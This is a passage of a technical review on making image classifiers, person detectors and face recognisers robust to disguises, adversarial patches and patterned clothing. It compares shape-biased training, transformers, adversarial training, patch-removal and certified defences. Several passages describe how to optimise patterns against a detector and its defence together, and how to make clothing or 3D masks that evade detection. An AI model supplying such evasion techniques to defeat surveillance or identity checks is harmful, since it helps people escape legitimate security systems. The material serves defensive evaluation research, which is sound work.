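The large loss on dog breeds could be partly due to changing the pooling without retraining the filters. But the earlier design lost even more on dogs, although its filters were trained with the wider spacing, so there is probably a real trade-off. Telling breeds apart depends on details of the coat and face, and telling people apart may be more like this than like telling a car from a cat. If so, a strong preference for coarse shape could make recognition worse even for people who aren't in disguise.

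### Taking details out during training

Removing information from every image can make a network less accurate, because the texture or colour that misleads it about a disguised object helps it recognise ordinary ones. Two recent methods remove information only during training, and the trained network then processes normal photographs.

Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, penalised a network for responding differently to an image and to a blurred version of it. Blurring removes the high-frequency part of an image, which is the part that changes over short distances and contains most of the fine texture. The loss is:

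L = L_class + 0.2 × Σ MSE(a, a′)

L_class is the usual loss for naming the wrong category. For each of the first three convolutional layers, a is the layer's output for its normal input and a′ is its output for a blurred copy. MSE is the mean squared difference between them, so the penalty is zero if blurring doesn't change the output.

On small images from ten categories, average accuracy across 19 kinds of corruption rose from 68.3% to 68.6%, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8% on blurred images, as one would expect from this training, but fell from 51.5% to 49.6% on noisy ones. A second method, which brought the embeddings of images from the same category closer together without removing any detail, had a higher average accuracy of 69.1%. Ranabhat and colleagues tested no attacks and did not measure whether either network relied more on shape.

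Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, report larger and more varied gains. They used recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and therefore captures mostly edges. The recordings show ImageNet photographs on a monitor. One network, the teacher, learned to classify the recordings. A second, the student, then trained on the ordinary photographs, with a loss that also rewarded it for matching the teacher's predictions:

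L = (1 − α) L_label + α T² L_teacher

L_label measures errors against the correct category, and L_teacher measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. T controls how much the less likely categories count in that comparison. With the researchers' values of α = 0.2 and T = 3, L_label has a weight of 0.8 and L_teacher has a weight of 1.8. The teacher classified only 48% of the recordings correctly, but it could not have learned to rely on colour.

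As a control, the researchers trained another student with a teacher that had learned from Canny edge maps, which a standard program extracts from ordinary photographs.

| Student | Ordinary photographs | Shifted colours | Sketches | Accuracy lost to fine-grained noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 73.9% | 61.8% | 23.7% | 29.6 points |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 28.1% | 12.2 points |
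| Canny-edge teacher | 71.1% | 66.1% | 27.9% | 35.5 points |

The shifted-colour test is the closest to a cosmetic change. Both edge-based students recognised objects in the wrong colours better than the ordinary one did, so the benefit does not require a special camera. A respray or a dyed coat should therefore affect such a network less. However, the test changed the colours of the whole image rather than of one object. Patterns also add edges, so a network that relies on edges might recognise a van well in a new plain colour but badly when it is covered in stripes.

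The benefit against optimised attacks is much less certain. Kihara and colleagues report it only for changes of up to 1 brightness level out of 255. Even then, the student beat the ordinary network in 19 of 30 combinations of network, attack and strength, and most of the exceptions involved the two largest networks. When both networks trained for longer on more varied images, the advantage against attacks disappeared, but smaller gains on colours (1.8 points) and sketches (2.0 points) remained.

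The student was also less resistant than the ordinary network to severe pixelation, which breaks up edges. This could be a problem for surveillance cameras, because a distant person may fill only a few dozen pixels.

### Does relying on shape make a network robust?

Much of this work assumes that relying more on shape makes a network more robust. This is plausible, but training changes that increase shape bias often have other effects, which could be the real cause of the robustness.

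Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, increased ResNet50's shape bias without altering its architecture. They distorted the colours of the training images, added blur and noise, and cropped less severely so that more of the object stayed in view. Each row of the table adds to the changes in the rows above.

| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Sketches |
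|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Milder cropping | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent changes and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Architecture had much less effect. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a shape bias of only 20.3%. Replacing ResNet50's convolutions with local attention lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%.

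Shape bias and accuracy on sketches did not rise together. Colour distortion alone produced about two thirds of the improvement on sketches while shape bias rose by only 6 points. In the last two rows, shape bias rose by almost 14 points and accuracy on sketches did not improve. Any network that can do without texture and colour has an advantage on sketches, so good results on them do not imply resistance to noise or attacks.

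In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested more directly whether shape bias makes networks resist image corruption. Training on stylised photographs was already known to increase both. If shape was responsible, training on edge maps, which contain shape and hardly any texture, should work at least as well. They trained small CNNs on 20 ImageNet categories, using ordinary photographs and varying the additional images. All the networks got about 87% of unaltered photographs right. The middle columns show how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture in 100 images where the two conflicted.

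| Additional training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised images help because they vary so much in appearance, and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product. These results are strong evidence that relying on shape is not enough to withstand random corruption. They do not show whether the edge-trained network would have coped better with a repainted object, since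 noise and blur also damage the edges it relied on.

Some results suggest the opposite. *Edges to Shapes to Concepts* (2023) found that adding edge maps to training images made networks more sensitive to shape and more accurate on unusual photographs and artistic renderings of objects. But the networks had to separate relevant edges from misleading ones, so the extra variety may have helped here too.

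*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 networks and found that those with a higher shape bias tended to resist faint attacks better. Shape bias may be a result of this resistance rather than its cause, because training on attacked images raised average shape bias from 29% to 72%. That training did not improve resistance to corruption. Kim and colleagues scored shape and texture separately and showed that a network trained this way can have a high shape bias but still be worse than an ordinary network at using shape.

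Ordinary CNNs may already have learned many of the features they need to recognise altered images. Mummadi and colleagues used blurred images to adjust only the settings that scale and shift the values between a trained network's layers. The network's accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%, although its filters stayed the same. Hermann and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover an object's shape from AlexNet's internal values more often than its texture, even though AlexNet itself classified images more by texture. A developer might therefore make a system more resistant to a disguise by giving more weight to features it already has, but would need to know what kind of disguise to expect.

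### CNNs and transformers with similar training

Vision transformers have weaker built-in biases than CNNs, so comparing the two should show whether those biases help. However, the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that many early comparisons could not show this, because they compared large transformers trained on a lot of data with smaller CNNs.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. Both were trained on ImageNet for the same number of passes, and both got about 77% of ordinary photographs right. When attacks changed pixels by about a quarter of a brightness level, the transformer did slightly better, getting 22.1% right compared with 17.8% for ResNet50. At four levels, neither model got any right.

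After training on attacked images, DeiT-S still seemed more robust, scoring 35.5% against 26.4% for ResNet50. The difference came from the function used between layers, a small design choice unrelated to attention. ResNet50 uses a function with a sharp corner at zero, while DeiT-S uses a smooth one. With the smooth function, ResNet50 also reached 35.5%.

They then pasted four patches with optimised textures into each image, covering up to 10% of it. These patches resemble an optimised sticker more closely than faint changes to every pixel do.

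| Network and training | Accuracy with patches |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 19.7% |
| DeiT-S, with varied training images | 47.7% |
| ResNet50, trained on images with pasted-in rectangles | 49.1% |
| ResNet50, with pasted-in rectangles and other random changes | 52.4% |

The transformer's apparent lead came entirely from its training images, since a CNN trained on pasted-in rectangles coped with the patches just as well.

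Other patch experiments disagree about which design is weaker. Transformers cut an image into squares. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that the transformer DeiT coped better than a ResNet when natural corruption affected some of these squares, but worse when optimised patches filled them. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) also tested patches that did not line up with the squares. Another transformer, XCiT-S, was more robust than both DeiT-S and ResNet50, but misaligned patches fooled it more often than aligned ones. People wearing a pattern can't control how it lines up with the squares, so tests with aligned patches may be a poor guide to clothing or stickers.

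Transformers have a better record on images that are unusual but not optimised to fool a model. In their default comparison, Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S scored 9.0 points higher than ResNet50 on difficult natural photographs and 4.7 points higher on stylised ones. They attribute most of this advantage to the attention-based design. But ResNet50 dates from 2015, and newer CNNs have borrowed many ideas from transformers. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found no clear winner once they included ConvNeXt, a newer CNN. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that a CNN with redesigned components can do better than a transformer on unusual images.

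Hesse and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2025. They left out CNNs designed before 2020, paired networks whose sizes differed by less than a million weights, and balanced the kinds of training between the two groups. Both groups averaged 81% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The first three rows of the table give accuracy as a share of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Measure | CNNs | Transformers |
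|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | 62% | 69% |
| Sketches, stylised images and other unusual pictures | 54% | 62% |
| Faint optimised attacks | 11% | 20% |
| Shape bias | 29% | 32% |

The differences are statistically significant for corrupted and unusual images, but not for attacks or shape bias. Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they could only roughly match the training. Transformers trained on a larger version of ImageNet kept more of their accuracy on corrupted images (75% instead of 69%) but less under attack (17% instead of 21%).

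Transformers' advantage on unusual images does not seem to come from better use of shape. *In Transformer We Trust?* attributes their higher score on a set of difficult photographs (28.1%, against 6.5% for comparable CNNs) mainly to shape bias. However, Hesse and colleagues found almost the same shape bias in both groups, and Hermann and colleagues found that attention did not increase it. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested recognition of objects drawn as broken outlines, using only networks trained on the standard ImageNet photographs. CNNs averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

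None of these matched comparisons includes makeup, clothing or repainted objects. The closest is Borsukiewicz and colleagues' test of face paint, in which a transformer did no better on average than CNNs trained on the same photographs.

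## Can a system be made to withstand patterns designed against it?

Developers can make recognition systems much harder to fool with optimised patterns, but every defence so far has serious limits. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only small patches in still images. Others work well against patterned clothing unless the clothing was designed to defeat them.

### Training on attacked images

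Adversarial training extends the idea of training on covered faces. Software attacks the network throughout its training, and the network learns from the attacked images:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here x is a training image, y is the right answer, f_θ is the network with weights θ, and L is the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. δ is the change to the image, and ε is the most it may alter any pixel. The inner part (max) searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. Software can't try every change, so it follows the gradient, as it does when optimising a face pattern. The outer part (min) then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

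This can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary images, by about 13 percentage points for the ResNet50 in Dapello and colleagues' comparison. Among person detectors, Faster R-CNN loses almost no accuracy on people without a pattern, but YOLOv8's accuracy fell so far that Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, had to replace part of the detector. Even then, YOLOv8's average precision on ordinary images was only 66%, compared with 96% for Faster R-CNN.

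Training on small pixel changes may not protect against a large visible pattern. The changes are typically limited to 4 brightness levels out of 255, so the inner search never tries anything like a printed pattern, which can turn a black pixel white. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore pasted a patch onto people in the training images, altering only the parts of the patch that most affected the loss, and also added faint changes to the whole image. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision in digital tests, with each attack optimised against the network being tested.

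| Training | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint changes only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on faint changes helped more than one might expect, while training on patches alone gave almost no protection, even against patches. Doubling the width of the training patches in one version of PBCAT lowered its score against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%, possibly because a large patch hides too much of the person for the network to learn from.

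The benefit of faint changes also depends on the detector. They gave DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, no protection against either kind of clothing, and they made FCOS more vulnerable to patches, lowering its score from 53.9% to 29.9%. PBCAT improved both detectors, though DN-DETR still scored only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

### Finding and removing the pattern

Another approach is to clean the image before the detector processes it. A defence called LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi finds areas where pixel values are unusually unpredictable and fills them in. NAPGuard uses a second network trained to find patches, and NutNet uses a model of normal images to find regions that don't fit.

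*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 11 detectors. Without a defence, patches reduced average precision to 31%. NutNet, NAPGuard and PAD each raised it to about 76%, but PAD took around 30 seconds per image. NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, yet NutNet was better at stopping attacks, so a defence doesn't need to outline a patch perfectly.

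The researchers also photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at different distances, angles and light levels, which gave 540 frames. Defences that had done well in digital tests mostly did well on these images too. PAD was an exception because it often mistook people for patches and removed them.

The designers of these patches had not taken the defences into account. A designer who knows about a defence can add it to the quantity that the software minimises:

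L = L_hide + μ L_found

L_hide is the detector's "person" score, L_found measures how strongly the pattern triggers the defence, and μ sets the balance between them. Against LGS, L_found can penalise sharp differences between pixels, which produces a smoother pattern. Against NAPGuard, it can be the second network's confidence score for a patch.

Designing a pattern to evade a defence works best when the pattern doesn't need the property that the defence looks for. Zheng and colleagues found that Jedi held up fairly well, and argue that a pattern with more predictable pixels is also worse at fooling the detector. PAD also held up, because it relies on a large, complex model that makes the gradient hard to calculate. This is less reassuring, since a designer might get around the difficulty with an approximation or by trial and error.

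### What a fair test requires

A fair test assumes that the pattern's designer knows both the detector and the defence, and optimises the pattern against both together. If part of the defence, such as a yes-or-no decision to remove a region, has no useful gradient, the tester should substitute an approximation of that part when calculating the gradient. The tester should also try several attacks and report the one that reduces the detector's accuracy the most.

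Zhang, Chang and colleagues did this for their own defence, ASD. It separates an image into coarse and fine detail and blurs regions where the detail is unusually strong. They tested it with a standard Faster R-CNN and with one trained on faint attacks. The table gives average precision, so the lowest figure in each column marks the most damaging attack.

| How the designer adapted the patch | ASD, standard detector | ASD, adversarially trained detector |
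|---|---|---|
| Optimised it through the whole system | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Also penalised strong detail | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Used only a narrow range of brightness | 58.8% | 92.7% |

The third attack did the most damage to the standard detector and the least to the other detector, so no single attack would have tested both fairly. Adversarial training without ASD scored 55.5%, so the two defences work much better together than separately.

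The researchers argue that ASD blurs patterns with strong detail and adversarial training deals with faint ones. They prove that a faint change always has weak detail, but their argument relies on the reverse, that a change with weak detail is always faint. This is false, because a large block of flat colour has no detail inside it and can still greatly change every pixel it covers. A broad, smooth pattern could in principle get past both parts, although the one that used a narrow range of brightness did not.

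Tests also need to vary the size of the pattern. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that limits unusually large values inside the network. It helped against patches of the usual size, but not against an adapted patch one and a half times as wide.

Testing a system on a ready-made collection of attacked images is more convenient but less demanding than searching for new attacks. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) presents a collection that makes testing more than 200 times faster than a fresh search. It scores each kind of change separately, since a system that resists one may be vulnerable to another. But images made in advance can't adapt to a new defence, so a good score doesn't show that the system would withstand attacks designed by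 someone who knows how it works.

### Clothes designed against a defence

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the most demanding physical test. They optimised patterns against different versions of Faster R-CNN and made each into a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned on the spot in front of a camera. An attack succeeded if the detector drew no "person" box with both confidence and overlap above 0.5. The table gives attack success rates for five of the ten systems tested. The last column is for clothes optimised against three versions at once: the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and one that limits large internal values.

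| Detector tested | Clothes designed for the undefended detector | Clothes designed for the adversarially trained detector | Clothes designed for three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| Adversarially trained | 5% | 77% | 65% |
| With LGS | 28% | 79% | 83% |
| With Jedi | 79% | 84% | 88% |
| With NAPGuard | 96% | 68% | 96% |

Adversarial training was an excellent defence against clothes designed to fool the undefended detector, but not against clothes designed to fool the adversarially trained one. The 5% also suggests that a loud pattern alone doesn't hide people from this detector. NAPGuard probably never recognised the clothing as a patch, because its results match the undefended detector's exactly.

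The clothes in the last column succeeded at least 65% of the time against all nine defences, including seven that the researchers had not used in the optimisation. Seen from the front, they succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. Most defences did better from the side, where less of the pattern was visible.

PBCAT and the combination of ASD with adversarial training were not among the nine, and their physical tests were easier. Zhang, Chang and colleagues used recordings of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes designed to fool an undefended detector. That detector's average precision was 0.2% on AdvTexture and 5.9% on AdvCaT, while the combined defence scored 100% on both. Adversarial training alone scored 99% and 100%, so ASD could add hardly anything. Li, Zhu and colleagues report that PBCAT found the wearers in most frames of four similar videos.

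Neither result shows how well the defence would work against clothes designed to defeat it. The adaptive digital tests are a better guide. In those, the combined defence scored 70% against AdvTexture and 55% against AdvCaT, a large improvement on almost zero, but many wearers would still go undetected. The three research teams overlap and are mostly based at Tsinghua University, so independent tests would be useful.

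### A guarantee against small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the system's answer on a given image, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced one that works with any image classifier. It blacks out part of the image with a square mask and has the network classify the rest.

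The masks must be large enough and close enough together that at least one covers the entire patch. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. In a six-by-six grid, the masks then start 33 pixels apart, so each is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the image.

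PatchCleanser classifies an image in up to three steps:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks in turn. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each minority answer, keeps the mask that produced it and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If every answer still agrees with the minority one, it returns that.
3. If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer.

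To certify an image, a tester takes an unpatched version with a known label and checks the network's answer under every pair of masks. There are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, plus 36 cases in which both masks are in the same place, making 666. If all 666 answers are right, no patch of the assumed size can make the procedure return a wrong label.

To see why, suppose somebody adds a patch to a certified image. At least one mask covers the whole patch, and the result is identical to a masked image that the network has already classified correctly. The 36 answers in the first step therefore can't all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second step, because one of the added masks will cover the patch and bring back the right answer. The procedure can't end with a wrong majority answer either. If the majority were wrong, the right answer from the mask covering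 the patch would be in the minority, and it would already have passed the second step, because adding any second mask to that one still gives the right answer.

Certifying an image with PatchCleanser requires the true label and an unpatched version of the image, which nobody has when the system is in use. Its certified accuracy therefore estimates how often the system is safe, but doesn't guarantee a correct result for any particular photograph. *MRCert* (2026) describes a method that can certify images that already contain a patch.

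PatchGuard, an earlier defence, instead limits how much of the image each feature depends on. If each feature depends on a window 17 pixels wide, and neighbouring windows start 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 36 of the 676 windows, so most of the evidence stays intact. In an ordinary deep network, a patch could affect nearly every feature in the last layers. But small windows prevent the network from relating distant parts of an object, which lowers its accuracy on all images.

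Two recent papers report higher certified accuracy than the original PatchCleanser. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masking. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) keeps PatchCleanser's procedure but trains the network on images covered by pairs of that procedure's masks.

| Defence | Images | Patch size | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy |
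|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser, normal training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, training on masked signs | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

CertMask's lead over PatchCleanser may be smaller than it looks. CertMask covers each possible patch position with six masks, and if the predictions disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times. It is unclear which label it returns if a patch makes a wrong label appear six times too. PatchCleanser resolves such cases with a second round of masking, so its 62.1% may be a stronger guarantee than CertMask's 75.5%.

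In the traffic-sign results, certification depended heavily on where the useful information was. A normally trained network got about 3% of signs wrong when a mask was at the edge and 50% to 59% wrong when it was over the centre, hiding the digits of a speed limit. Training on masked signs largely solved this, but Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches.

### Why the guarantee does not cover a garment or a face

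Larger patches need larger masks, which eventually hide too much of the image. A patch 112 pixels square covers a quarter of a 224-pixel-square image, and a six-by-six grid of mask positions then needs masks 130 pixels wide. Two of these masks can hide about 65% of the image, and PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to 20.5%.

A patterned shirt and trousers cover nearly all of a person, so a mask that hides them leaves the network little except the head, hands and background from which to recognise a person. Face paint is a harder case, because a mask that covers all of the paint also covers the face. Sharif and colleagues' glasses frames took up only 6.5% of the picture, but they stretched across the whole eye region, so a rectangular mask over them would hide the part of the face that recognition seems to depend on most.

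Using several smaller masks does not solve the problem. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of a sample of ImageNet images against two patches each covering 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against a single patch covering 2%. The number of combinations to check rises quickly with each extra patch, and a repeating texture works like many patches.

Some certified defences have a weaker guarantee and only raise an alarm when they find signs of a patch. One called Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images to this weaker standard, again with a 2% patch. An attacker can set off the alarm on purpose, which is a serious problem for a driverless car but less so at a passport gate, where an officer can take over. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that one alarm-based method's certified accuracy fell considerably as the patch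 grew.

Certified defences for object detectors also require the number and size of patches in advance. When Zheng and colleagues tested two of them with one patch per person, both reached an average precision of about 69% with YOLOv3, while NutNet, which offers no guarantee, reached 87%.

### Combining cues and sensors

A second cue helps most when it fails on different occasions from the first. But a system that raises an alarm when either detector finds someone also produces the false alarms of both. A passport gate can instead require both cues to match, which makes impersonation harder but turns away more genuine travellers.

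The designer can also target both cues, as Zhu and colleagues did with clothing for visible and thermal cameras. Similarly, the designer can target both a face recogniser and the presentation attack detection that works alongside it. According to *Face De-Identification*, presentation attack detection makes flat accessories less useful because it can detect them. But Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe a method called AT3D, which computes a wearable, 3D-printable textured mask that can evade both systems.

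Adding a second defence can fail because it doesn't detect the attack. In Zhang, Chang and colleagues' digital tests, adding NAPGuard to an adversarially trained detector raised average precision from 55% to 82% against a patch. It didn't help against AdvTexture clothing, where average precision was 28% with NAPGuard and 29% without it.

The most useful cues to add should be those that a printed pattern can't change, such as depth or gait. A person can still alter their walk or hide their build under loose clothes, but would have to do so while wearing the pattern. There seems to be no physical test of this combination, or of a face recogniser with a defence against patterns designed to defeat it.
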